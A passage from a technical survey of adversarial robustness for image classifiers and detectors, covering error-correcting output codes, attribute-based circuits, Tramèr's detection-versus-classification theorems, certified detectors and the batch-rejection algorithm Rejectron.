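|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.3 | 40.3 |
| PGD | 82.5 | 47.0 |
| Metzen and colleagues' attack | 31.9 | 21.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 32.9 | 8.3 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 30.0 | 6.7 |

Failing to detect weak noise does little harm, since the noise hardly affects the segmentation. The low figures for the attack on cars matter more. That attack leaves most of the picture correctly labelled, so few pixels are inconsistent.

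For object detection, the tests used BDD100K and two general collections of photographs, Pascal VOC and COCO. The attacks invented objects, erased them, gave them wrong labels or simply increased the overall error. The rejection rates for the regression score, again with 5 per cent false alarms, were:

| Change to the image | Pascal VOC | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Invented objects | 83.9 | 62.3 |
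| Wrong labels | 81.9 | 47.6 |
| Erased objects | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.2 | 4.7 |

An attack that erases objects may be the most dangerous kind for a vehicle, and against it the detector did worse than rejecting 5 per cent of images at random. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that a strong attack makes the network confidently label objects as background, which weakens any detector that relies on objects. The bits are then all consistent with the same wrong answer.

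Another measure of a detector is the chance that it scores an altered image higher than an unaltered one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. Over all changes to Cityscapes images, the quantile score reached 80.2 per cent with a small segmentation network called SegFormer, compared with 71.6 per cent for the entropy of an ordinary network's probabilities. An earlier detector reached 80.7 per cent, but it runs the network three times, on the original and on simplified versions of the image. HadamardNet needs only one run and adds less than 2 per cent to the computation. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, the average inconsistency reached only 56.0 per cent, slightly below the ordinary baselines.

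The code accounts for less than half of the improvement. In a separate test with a larger network, DeepLabv3+, detection by entropy reached 72.5 per cent. Görnhardt and colleagues then kept the one-hot labels but removed softmax, so that the outputs could contradict each other. Detection by measuring this inconsistency reached 76.9 per cent. Replacing the one-hot labels with Hadamard codewords raised it to 80.4 per cent.

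Long codewords reduce ordinary accuracy slightly on some datasets and noticeably on others. The table compares the same networks with both kinds of label. Segmentation accuracy is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class, divided by their combined area and averaged over classes. For Pascal VOC, the table gives average precision, the standard measure for object detection.

| Data and network | One-hot labels | Hadamard codewords |
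|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, SegFormer | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| BDD100K, SegFormer | 59.5 | 57.6 |
| ADE20K, SegFormer | 37.7 | 35.2 |
| Pascal VOC, Faster R-CNN | 41.0 | 40.4 |

Görnhardt and colleagues didn't test informed attackers. All their attacks are designed to change the network's labels or boxes, and none is designed to keep the inconsistency low as well. Every step of the decoder is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the inconsistency and could easily add this aim. The rejection rates therefore apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.

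### Designing or learning the code

Hadamard codes separate all pairs of classes equally, but their lengths are limited to powers of two, or one less if the constant bit is dropped. A designer who wants another length has to search for a code. The codewords should be far apart, but no two bits should split the classes the same way, even with 0 and 1 swapped, since the classifiers for those bits would then make the same mistakes. Each bit should also divide the training examples fairly evenly.

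Gupta and Amin, in *Scalable design of Error-Correcting Output Codes using Discrete Optimization with Graph Coloring* (2022), build the code a few bits at a time. At each step, a solver chooses the new bits that increase the minimum distance most. To check in advance whether an increase is possible, they draw a graph with one point per class and connect every pair of classes whose codewords are currently at the minimum distance. The minimum distance increases only if every connected pair gets different new bits. Two new bits can take four values, so adding two bits can increase the minimum distance only if the graph can be coloured with four colours so that no two connected points share one.

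The method works for up to 500 classes, while their earlier *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification* (2020) was limited to about 50. With 100 classes and 200-bit codewords, the new method reached a minimum distance of 88, compared with 80 for the best of 10,000 random codes. Plotkin's bound puts the maximum at 101. With 500 classes and 1,000 bits, the advantage over random codes nearly disappeared, at 444 to 441.

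Accuracy on unaltered images improved only modestly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 200-bit code reached 62.15 per cent and an ordinary network 59.19 per cent. But one binary classifier per class, equivalent to one-hot labels with a minimum distance of 2, reached 62.58 per cent, so a larger distance between codewords evidently doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Gupta and Amin concede that for large numbers of classes their codes improve only marginally on Hadamard and random codes. They expect their codes to be robust against attacks, but the 2022 experiments don't test this.

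Another option is to learn the codewords from the data. Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, first train a network to give similar outputs for two edited versions of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. A penalty keeps the bits from duplicating each other. The codeword of a class is then the average output for its training images, so it's a list of real numbers instead of bits. In one version of the method, the codewords continue to change as training proceeds. Another version takes the finished codewords and trains a new network on them from scratch. The table gives the percentage of correct labels:

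| Data and attack | Ordinary network | Changing codewords | Finished codewords, new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 86.27 | 90.28 | 84.28 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 4.63 | 40.77 | 21.94 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0 | 3.21 | 14.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 92.7 | 92.64 | 92.42 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 7.75 | 12.65 | 35.09 |
| Traffic signs, none | 92 | 89.67 | 57.85 |
| Traffic signs, PGD | 1.79 | 4.67 | 12.96 |

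Part of the gain comes from the initial training on edited pictures. A network with similar initial training but no codewords correctly labelled 19.96 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images under FGSM, and 7.76 per cent of the traffic signs under PGD, more than the version with changing codewords did. Chou and Chen's experiments don't include hand-designed or random codes, though they claim an advantage over both. Their networks also label every input, so the results don't show how well learned codewords would detect attacks. The version that resisted PGD best on traffic signs mislabelled 87 per cent of the attacked images, and it was about a third less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered ones.

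## What the distance between codewords guarantees

The minimum distance of an output code is measured in output bits, but an attacker's budget limits changes to the input. Verma and Swami argue that a long code forces the attacker to change many outputs. Whether this takes a larger perturbation depends on how far the input must move to flip each bit and whether one movement can flip several bits at once.

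### From bit margins to a detection radius

For a given input, a bit's margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that flips it. The margins lead to a conditional guarantee, which is an original calculation and not a result from the papers on output codes. It assumes that every bit is correct on the unaltered input and that the system accepts only exact codewords.

1. A perturbation smaller than a bit's margin can't flip that bit.
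2. To turn the right codeword into another one, the attacker has to flip at least d bits, where d is the minimum distance.
3. The perturbation must therefore be at least as large as the margins of d different bits, and so at least as large as the d-th smallest margin.

The bits' margins, in increasing order, are m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on, and d is the minimum distance between codewords. The system rejects every wrong string of bits that results from a perturbation smaller than m_d. If it tolerates up to t wrong bits, as few as d − t flips can produce a wrong label, and the limit falls to m_(d−t). Each bit that is already wrong on the unaltered input can lower the limit to the next smaller margin.

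Take d = 4 and margins of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, with all other margins larger:

| How the system treats the output | Flips needed for a wrong label | No wrong label below |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the nearest codeword | 2 | 0.5 |
| Corrects one wrong bit, rejects the rest | 3 | 0.6 |
| Accepts only exact codewords | 4 | 0.9 |

With a minimum distance of 1, the guarantee would extend only to the smallest margin, 0.2. The strictest system extends it to 0.9, but an attacker who only wants to cause a rejection still needs no more than 0.2.

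The limit is higher if flipping the easiest bits doesn't produce another codeword. In the eight-bit Hadamard code, suppose the correct class is C and bits 3, 4, 5 and 7 have the four smallest margins, while the others have margins of at least 1.2. Flipping those four bits doesn't produce a codeword, because every other codeword differs from C's in at least one of bits 2, 6 and 8. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation of at least 1.2 instead of 0.9.

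Exact margins are hard to compute for a deep network, but a proven lower bound on each margin is enough for the guarantee. Such a bound follows from a limit on how quickly the bit's output can change as the input moves. Running attacks can't establish a lower bound, because an attack that flips a bit with a perturbation of 0.7 shows only that the margin is at most 0.7.

### When one direction flips many bits

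The d-th smallest margin is only a lower limit, because the attacker has to flip all d bits with the same perturbation. How much this takes depends on the directions to which the bits respond. Suppose that each bit is the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels, and measure perturbations in the l2 norm:

| The four bits | Smallest perturbation that flips all four |
|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions, margins 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 | 1.21 |
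| One shared direction, the same margins | 0.9 |
| One shared direction, every margin 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the attacker adds four perpendicular steps with a combined length of √(0.2² + 0.5² + 0.6² + 0.9²) = 1.21. In the last row, all four bits depend on one feature and change at the same point, so an attacker can produce four errors as easily as one, even though the code still has a distance of 4.

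Perpendicular directions help less against an l-infinity attacker. If the bits depend on separate groups of pixels, the attacker can change all the groups at once, and the norm measures only the largest change. Flipping all four bits then takes a perturbation of size 0.9. If every margin were 0.2, a perturbation of size 0.2 would be enough, even though the bits had no pixels in common. The attacker needs a larger perturbation only if the bits require conflicting changes to the same pixels.

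Most networks compute one list of features and derive every output bit from it, so a longer codeword adds outputs but no features. In the Iowa group's Theorem 1, the attacker gives an input the same features as a clean signal of another class. Every bit that depends only on those features then takes its value for that class, so the output is exactly the other class's codeword. The size of the perturbation doesn't depend on the length of the code.

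Dietterich and Bakiri warned that output codes work only if the errors in different bits are relatively uncorrelated, so each bit has to split the classes into two groups in a different way. This is hard with few classes, because K classes can be split into two nonempty groups in only 2^(K−1) − 1 ways. Three classes allow only three splits, which are the ones that one-hot labels already use.

Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, measured the effect of shared features on CIFAR-10. They gave each bit its own output layers, but let groups of four bits, two bits or one bit share the earlier layers, which extract the features. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly under the strongest l-infinity attack on each model, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value:

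| Bits sharing their early layers | 16-bit code, distance 8 | 32-bit code, distance 16 | 64-bit code, distance 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| 1 (separate networks) | 26.4 | 25.0 | 23.6 |

Using separate networks helped far more than lengthening the code. With separate networks, quadrupling the distance between codewords brought no improvement, which Philippon and Gagné attribute to the questions being more alike in their longer codes. At a perturbation budget of 0.08, accuracy fell to about zero for all the codes.

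Philippon and Gagné also counted the wrong bits in the attacked outputs. With shared layers, the most common count was the code's minimum distance, so many outputs had enough errors to match another codeword exactly. With 16 separate networks, the counts were more spread out, with a small peak near four errors, the fewest that can change the label in that code. A detector could reject an output with four errors because it lies at least four flips from every codeword. However, they didn't test rejection, and their attacks only needed to make the label wrong, not to reach an exact codeword.

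### Random errors and the effective distance

Correlated errors limit the benefit of distance between codewords even without an attacker. *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* (Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the error rate depends on the code when the bits contain random noise.

In the model, an ideal classifier for a bit outputs the total probability of all classes whose codewords have a 1 in that position. To represent a real classifier, the model adds a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) of the ideal probability p. The errors of different bits are independent. For each codeword, the decoder multiplies the probabilities that the classifiers give to its bits, then chooses the class with the largest product.

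Only the positions in which two codewords differ affect the choice between their classes. In the codes that Kumoi and colleagues analyse most fully, the total evidence for the more probable class grows roughly in proportion to the number of these positions, d, while the typical size of the total noise grows only as √d. Four times the distance thus gives about four times the evidence but only twice the noise. For K classes, the resulting bound is

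excess error ≤ (K − 1) · e^(−κd).

The excess error is the error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. The constant κ is larger when the noise is small and the most probable class is much more probable than the others. For general codes, the bound needs a further condition on the class probabilities.

Kumoi and colleagues simulated a case with σ = 1, in which the two most probable classes had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The decoder missed the most probable class in 7.3 per cent of trials at a distance of 8, 1.7 per cent at 16 and 0.06 per cent at 36, even though the number of classes rose from 6 to 20. One-hot labels can't reduce errors this way because the distance between them is always 2.

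With real images, the improvement levelled off. The researchers took features from a pretrained network, trained a simple classifier for each bit, and tried codes of different distances. The table gives the excess error in percentage points, compared with the best decoding of the full set of classifiers:

| Data | Classes | At distance 1 | At the largest distances tested | Levels off near distance |
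|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 4.4 | 0.07 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 5.1 | 0.09 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 16 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 24 |

At distances greater than the one in the last column, the remaining excess was smaller than the variation between runs, and adding more bits increased computation but barely improved accuracy.

To account for correlated errors, Kumoi and colleagues replace the Hamming distance with an effective distance,

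d_eff = d²/V,

where V is the variance of the total noise in the comparison between two classes. If the errors are independent, V = dσ² and the effective distance is d/σ², so it grows with every added bit. An error common to all bits does no harm if the codewords have equally many 1s, because it favours no class.

Errors that belong to a class are more damaging. Suppose that a photograph of a wolf looks somewhat like a dog. Every bit that separates wolves from dogs then contains evidence for the wrong side, and adding more such bits repeats the mistake. Kumoi and colleagues model this with a random error for each class, which enters every bit where that class has a 1. Let σ₀² be the variance of the independent errors and σ_c² the variance of the class errors. For codes with equally spaced codewords and equally many 1s in each, the effective distance is

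d_eff = d/(σ₀² + σ_c² · d/2).

It can never exceed 2/σ_c², however long the code. With σ₀² = 0.6 and σ_c² = 0.2, this limit is 10, and the value is 5 at a Hamming distance of 6, 8 at 24, and 9.4 at 96.

A comparison of two codes on CIFAR-100 suggests that real classifiers can be close to such a limit. The first code contained every question that separates two classes from the rest, and the second contained every question that separates three. With 8 to 12 classes, the second code had 2.5 to 4.5 times the Hamming distance of the first, but its error rate was 0.2 percentage points higher.

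To find out why, the researchers generated new labels from a trained network, so they knew the true probabilities and could measure each bit's errors and calculate the effective distances. On average over pairs of classes, the second code's effective distance was at most 1.04 times the first's. For the closest pair, it was 0.89 to 0.94 times the first's. This explains why the larger Hamming distance brought no gain, but not the size of the loss, which the Gaussian model overestimated about sixfold. When the researchers resampled the measured errors instead of using Gaussian noise, the prediction changed sign.

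The noise in these results is random rather than chosen by an attacker, so an exponentially small error rate doesn't imply a large detection radius. The bit margins give such a radius, but only if someone can prove how large they are.

### Training bits to make different mistakes

Song and colleagues tried to reduce correlated errors through both the code and the training. They chose a code by maximising the distance between codewords together with a measure of how differently any two bits divide the classes. The second aim mattered in an experiment on CIFAR-10, which compared their usual 30-bit code with one built from 15 bits and their opposites. Accuracy under a PGD attack was 71.6 per cent with the usual code and 31.1 per cent with the other, although its codewords were still far apart. A bit and its opposite tend to fail on the same inputs, so one mistake is counted twice in the Hamming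 distance.

Their training also included a diversity term, originally meant to make the output layer of one bit give both answers about equal probability when it received another bit's features. In the final design, all bits share one output layer, so the term no longer compares different bits and only rewards each bit for being less certain of its own answer. With a 10-bit code, accuracy under attack was still much higher with the term (41.2 per cent) than without it (17.0 per cent). Lower certainty can also make a network harder to attack in other ways, so the gain doesn't prove that the errors became independent. A test of four of the bits gives more direct evidence of independence, because perturbations designed to flip one bit seldom flipped the others.

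The networks for the bits shared the output layer and the first eight of their nine blocks of layers. Song and colleagues also trained fully separate networks, which were less accurate on both attacked and unaltered images. Under attack, their accuracy was 51.1 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent for the shared version. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the separate networks had 8.2 million parameters in total and the shared version only 0.5 million.

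Philippon and Gagné found that sharing had the opposite effect. The two groups used different networks, codes and training methods, and the strength of the attacks may also explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues suspected that two further attacks they tried were not well tuned.

Separate networks can also be trained to make each bit harder to flip. Philippon and Gagné trained each bit's network on perturbations designed to flip that bit. An attack on the whole 16-bit code has to flip only four bits, so the other networks would learn little from it. Accuracy under attack was 41.6 per cent with training on attacks against single bits and 34.2 per cent with training on attacks against the whole code. Accuracy on unaltered images was almost equal. This method is meant to increase the margins in the guarantee rather than the number of bits.

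### Recognisable attributes as bits

The positions of a codeword can also be attributes that people recognise, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign. Chen and Zhao (2025) study such a system in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*. A neural network first estimates the probability of each value of each attribute. A probabilistic circuit, a model that can calculate conditional probabilities efficiently, then gives the probability of each class for any combination of attribute values.

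The circuit weights each combination of attributes by its probability and adds up the results. For example, a no-entry sign has the attributes red, circle and slash. If an attack makes the network predict blue instead of red, most of the weight moves to "blue, circle, slash". This combination rarely occurs and may contribute little to the class "no entry", so the label can change even though the other two attributes are still correct.

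Chen and Zhao prevent this by decoding to the nearest class. For each class they collect the frequent combinations, which are those that occur more often than a set minimum. The distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ, and the minimum inter-class distance d is the smallest distance between frequent combinations of different classes. Let e be (d − 1)/2 rounded down, as in the rule for correcting errors. The neighbourhood of a class contains its own frequent combinations and all rare combinations within distance e of one of them. Neighbourhoods of different classes don't overlap, for the same reason that the spheres around codewords don't.

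The new method adds up the probabilities of all combinations in a neighbourhood and assigns the total to that neighbourhood's class. If d = 3, then e = 1, and "blue, circle, slash" still counts as evidence for a no-entry sign. The method always gives a label, but a detector could use the same neighbourhoods to reject images whose attributes probably lie outside all of them. Chen and Zhao don't test this.

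The first robustness result shows that an attack can change the class probabilities by at most the largest relative change in the probability of any neighbourhood. An attack that only moves probability between combinations in the same neighbourhood therefore leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

The main theorem compares the two methods under two conditions:

- The attributes are independent given the image, so the network can multiply their probabilities.
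- The attribute network is randomised and satisfies differential privacy, which here means that no perturbation within the budget changes the probability of an attribute value by more than a factor of e^ε.

For n attributes, let α = e^(nε) − 1. The theorem limits the change in probabilities to α for the neighbourhood method, and to α times half the number of attribute combinations for the original circuit. With five digits as attributes, there are 100,000 combinations, so the limit for the original circuit is 50,000 times the limit for the neighbourhood method.

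These are upper limits on the damage, and the second is much looser than necessary. Under the same conditions, no combination's probability can change by more than α times its original value. The original probabilities sum to 1, so the sizes of the changes sum to at most α. The theorem measures change as half this sum, so the limit for the original circuit is α/2, which is lower than the theorem's limit for the neighbourhood method. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that neighbourhoods improve robustness. Neither limit depends on the distance between classes, and the independence condition doesn't stop one perturbation from changing several attributes.

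The evidence for neighbourhoods comes from the experiments. Chen and Zhao built four datasets with minimum distances of 3 to 5 by leaving out combinations that were too close together. In two of them, each image shows three or five handwritten digits side by side, and the label is their sum. The other two contain artificially edited faces and traffic signs. All methods labelled at least 98.5 per cent of the unaltered images correctly.

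With five digits, d was 5 and e was 2. An attack on one digit that could change each pixel by up to 0.11 reduced the original circuit's accuracy to below 40 per cent, while the neighbourhood method stayed above 80 per cent. When the attack targeted two digits, the neighbourhood method was 37 percentage points better than the best alternative. Its advantage tended to shrink when the attack targeted more than e digits, as expected from the distance rule. On the faces, both methods resisted the attack about equally well.

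Stability under attack does not guarantee accuracy. When Chen and Zhao enlarged the neighbourhoods to allow up to five wrong digits out of five, every neighbourhood contained all possible combinations. The output no longer depended on the image, so attacks had no effect, but accuracy was 29.9 per cent.

On the traffic signs, an attack on one attribute also caused many errors in the others, and the neighbourhood method did no better than the original circuit. The attributes in this dataset share features. Diamond-shaped signs are always white, so a network may learn to recognise the colour from the shape. With a minimum distance of 3, the method can correct only one wrong attribute. The side-by-side digits avoid this problem because each attribute has its own part of the image. Adversarial training on attacks against randomly chosen attributes reduced the spread of errors between attributes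 and made both methods more robust.

All these attacks targeted the attributes, not the final label directly. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) examines a broader family of models that predict recognisable concepts before predicting a label. It reports that these models resist small input changes better but are more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts themselves, and that their labels are not consistently more robust.

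## The case that detection is nearly as hard as correct classification

A detector can reject an altered input without working out the right label. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that this option at most doubles the perturbation size a system can withstand, compared with the best classifier that has to label every input. The proof does not account for computing time and makes no assumption about how the detector works, so it applies to label checks against the whole input, output codes and any other method.

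### Robust risk with and without detection

Tramèr measures both kinds of system by the share of inputs they fail on. Let x be an unaltered input whose correct label is y, and let ε be the largest perturbation the attacker may use.

- The robust risk of a classifier is the share of inputs x for which some input within ε of x gets a label other than y.
- The robust risk with detection is the share of inputs x that the system mislabels or rejects when unaltered, or for which it accepts some input within ε of x under a label other than y.

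Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk, with or without detection. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as a failure, so a detector can't do well by rejecting everything. It can reject any perturbed input without penalty, even if the perturbation is tiny and wouldn't have changed the label.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector has a robust accuracy of 80 per cent against perturbations up to ε. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 80 per cent against perturbations up to ε/2. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier takes these steps:

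1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that input's label.
3. If the detector rejects all of them, the classifier outputs a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on an input x, and let x̂ be any input within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the label given to x̂ is right, because the detector accepts no wrongly labeled input within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search for an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂ always succeeds, because x is one such input. The search may return a different input x′, but by the triangle inequality x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also right.

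The same reasoning explains why a code can correct half as many errors as it can detect. A receiver of the five-bit repetition code that gets 01010 can search all strings within two flips and will find 00000 but not 11111, which is three flips away. The Iowa detector has a detection radius of 2(r₀ − r), so the construction gives a classifier with a radius of r₀ − r, the same as choosing the nearest class set.

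The classifier is at least as accurate on unaltered inputs as the detector, because it copies every label that the detector gives. It also needs no further training data. Tramèr concludes that if robust classification requires a certain amount of data, so does robust detection at twice the size. He cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, for an artificial task with Gaussian data, making a classifier more robust takes more training examples however much computation is available. Known trade-offs between accuracy and robustness carry over in the same way. (The paper says that a trade-off for classifiers at size ε applies to detectors at ε/2, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

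### Turning a classifier into a detector

The opposite construction builds a detector from a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. The detector rejects an input x̂ if the classifier labels any input within ε/2 of x̂ differently from x̂ itself. Otherwise, it outputs the classifier's label for x̂.

If the classifier is robust up to ε/2 on an input x, it labels every point within ε/2 of x correctly, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. Suppose an attacker moves x to a point x̂ at most ε away. The midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier mislabels x̂, the detector rejects x̂ because the midpoint has a different label. The detector is therefore robust up to ε on at least as many inputs as the classifier is up to ε/2.

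This construction may lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose a classifier labels 95 per cent of images correctly but is robust up to ε/2 on only 80 per cent. The detector accepts the 80 per cent but raises false alarms on the other 15 per cent that are labelled correctly, because the classifier gives a different label to some input within ε/2 of each.

Tramèr states both theorems for any measure of distance, but this proof needs a midpoint between two images. One always exists under the l2 and l-infinity norms, but not when distance is the number of altered pixels. For example, no change alters half a pixel, so a classifier that is right on every unaltered image is robust to half-pixel changes, but that doesn't make one-pixel changes detectable. Neither theorem covers adversarial patches, which alter one region of an image as much as the attacker likes. The usual measure of a patch's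 size, its number of adjacent pixels, doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

### A test of published detectors

Tramèr uses the first construction to check whether published results are plausible. If a detector has 90 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, there must be a classifier with 90 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. At the time, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79 per cent.

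Many papers on detection report only false alarms and missed attacks. Tramèr adds these two rates to the error rate on unaltered images and subtracts the total from 100 per cent to get a lower bound on robust accuracy. For example, a detector with 20 per cent false alarms, 19 per cent missed attacks and 5 per cent ordinary errors has a robust accuracy of at least 56 per cent. This figure understates the robust accuracy because the sum counts some images twice.

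The survey covers 14 detectors, two of them on more than one dataset. The table shows eight of the survey's 16 comparisons. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the best classifier Tramèr knew of, at half the perturbation size.

| Data and norm | Perturbation size | Detector's claim | Best classifier at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| MNIST, l2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
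| CIFAR-10, l2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implies a classifier more robust than any then known, often by a wide margin. For example, a claim of 75 per cent at an l2 size of 2.9 implies a classifier that reaches 75 per cent at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 per cent. The other two detectors claim 66 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 30 per cent on ImageNet.

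None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr thinks it more likely that their results are wrong, since most of the detectors are simple statistical tests and most of the papers tried only fixed attacks. Stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. One group tested adaptive attacks and reported at least 74 per cent on MNIST at an l2 size of 8.9. That size is larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another digit, so an attacker could often replace the image with a real image of a different digit.

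Classifiers have improved since the survey, but not enough to make all of these claims plausible. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites 66.6 per cent as the best robust accuracy without rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The diffusion classifier that Chen and colleagues described the same year reached 75.67 per cent. The detector in the table with 81 per cent at 20/255 would imply a classifier with 81 per cent at 10/255, but the diffusion classifier falls short of 81 per cent even at 8/255.

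### How much the factor of two is worth

A defender of detection can accept both theorems and still object to the word "nearly". A code also detects only about twice as many errors as it can correct, and that factor of two was the reason for wanting a detector. Its value depends on how quickly robust accuracy falls as perturbations grow. Tramèr's second construction would turn the classifier with 79 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255 into a detector with 79 per cent at 8/255. That is about 12 percentage points more than the 66.6 per cent that Palumbo and colleagues cite for classification at 8/255, although the detector would also reject or mislabel 21 per cent of unaltered images.

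The theorems also put no limit on computing time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each can move up or down by as many as four brightness levels, there are up to 9^3,072 images to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. So a fast and reliable detector may exist even if nobody can build an equally reliable classifier that runs in a reasonable time. The survey compares detectors only with classifiers that people can run, so its conclusion also assumes that unlimited computation wouldn't make classifiers much more robust.

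For some artificial tasks this assumption is false. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a two-class task that has a very robust classifier, but for which no efficient algorithm can find even a slightly robust one. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that a certain problem about square numbers is hard to solve. Tramèr acknowledges that his theorems don't rule out an efficient detector for such a task.

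He doubts that natural images are like this. People recognise them despite small perturbations, so some efficient process for this must exist. Adversarial training already reaches 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and fails only on new ones, which suggests that it lacks data more than computing power. His construction also uses unlimited computation only to label images, not in training, where it might help more. These arguments are reasonable evidence but not proof. The diffusion classifier uses much more computation per image than an ordinary network and is more robust, though the gain may come from its better model of the data rather than the extra computation.

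A fast approximation of the second construction gives mixed results. Palumbo and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and ran a short attack on each input. The system rejected the input if this attack could change its label using a quarter of the attacker's budget. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 44.8 per cent without rejection to 63.4 per cent with it. But in a separate comparison of attacks on an adversarially trained network with rejection, the strongest attack reduced robust accuracy to 45.8 per cent. The benefit of rejection alone could therefore be from 1 to nearly 19 percentage points.

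### Certified detectors

Some fast detectors also provide a proof for each image. The oldest kind uses a certified classifier, which can prove for many inputs that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label, and rejects every input for which the proof fails. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, point out that this catches every adversarial example but may also reject unaltered inputs. This detector is an efficient version of Tramèr's second construction, but it may reject more inputs, because a proof can fail even when all nearby inputs have the same label.

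Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, instead train the classifier and detector together. They add an "abstain" output to the network and reject an input when this output is the largest. An image passes the check if, for every allowed perturbation, no wrong label's output exceeds both the right label's output and the abstain output.

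The method checks all perturbations at once by computing a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. At the midpoints, the result is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. Each input can deviate by 0.1, so the result can deviate by (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3 and lies between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges become the inputs to the next layer. The calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice. It treats values as if they varied independently, so the ranges grow wider than necessary and some robust images fail the check.

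Tramèr compares this detector with the best certified classifier he knew of, by Zhang and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations:

| Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the size |
|---|---|
| 37% at 8/255 | 39% at 4/255 |
| 32% at 16/255 | 33% at 8/255 |

The figures match almost exactly, as expected from the theorems. Tramèr admits that the match is weaker evidence than it looks. With unlimited computing time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every nearby input, so an inefficient classifier with much better certificates wouldn't be surprising.

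At the same perturbation size of 8/255, the certified detector reaches 37 per cent and the certified classifier 33 per cent, so the option to reject adds about four percentage points. The detector does this without a slow search, which addresses the concern that detection might require unlimited computation. But neither system is accurate enough for most uses. The detector trained for 8/255 labels only 44.4 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and the one trained for 16/255 only 33.6 per cent.

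*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) later improved these numbers somewhat by giving the network several abstain outputs, since a single one may not cover all the different perturbed images. Adding outputs alone doesn't help, because training sends nearly all perturbed images to a few of them. Adding a training term that forces the network to use them all raised provable robust accuracy by more than 5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2 per cent on MNIST, compared with a single abstain output.

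### Arbitrary inputs in a batch

Tramèr's theorems assume that the perturbation is limited in size and that each input is treated separately. Under other assumptions, rejection can do more than double the robust radius. In *Beyond Perturbations* by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), the attacker may submit any inputs, such as an explicit picture with a large coloured rectangle over part of it, and the system sees a batch of unlabelled inputs before it decides which to reject.

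The system needs to be able to reject inputs and to judge them as a batch. Training examples may provide no information about inputs that are very different from them, so a system that must label everything will sometimes have to guess. If the system judged each input alone, an attacker who found a single error could submit that input repeatedly and make nearly every label wrong, whereas the repetition is visible in a batch.

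The algorithm, Rejectron, chooses between two labels and assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to a known set of rules. It takes n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs:

1. It trains a classifier h that labels all the training examples correctly.
2. It looks for another rule in the set that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those it hasn't yet rejected.
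3. If there is such a rule, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops and uses h to label the remaining inputs.

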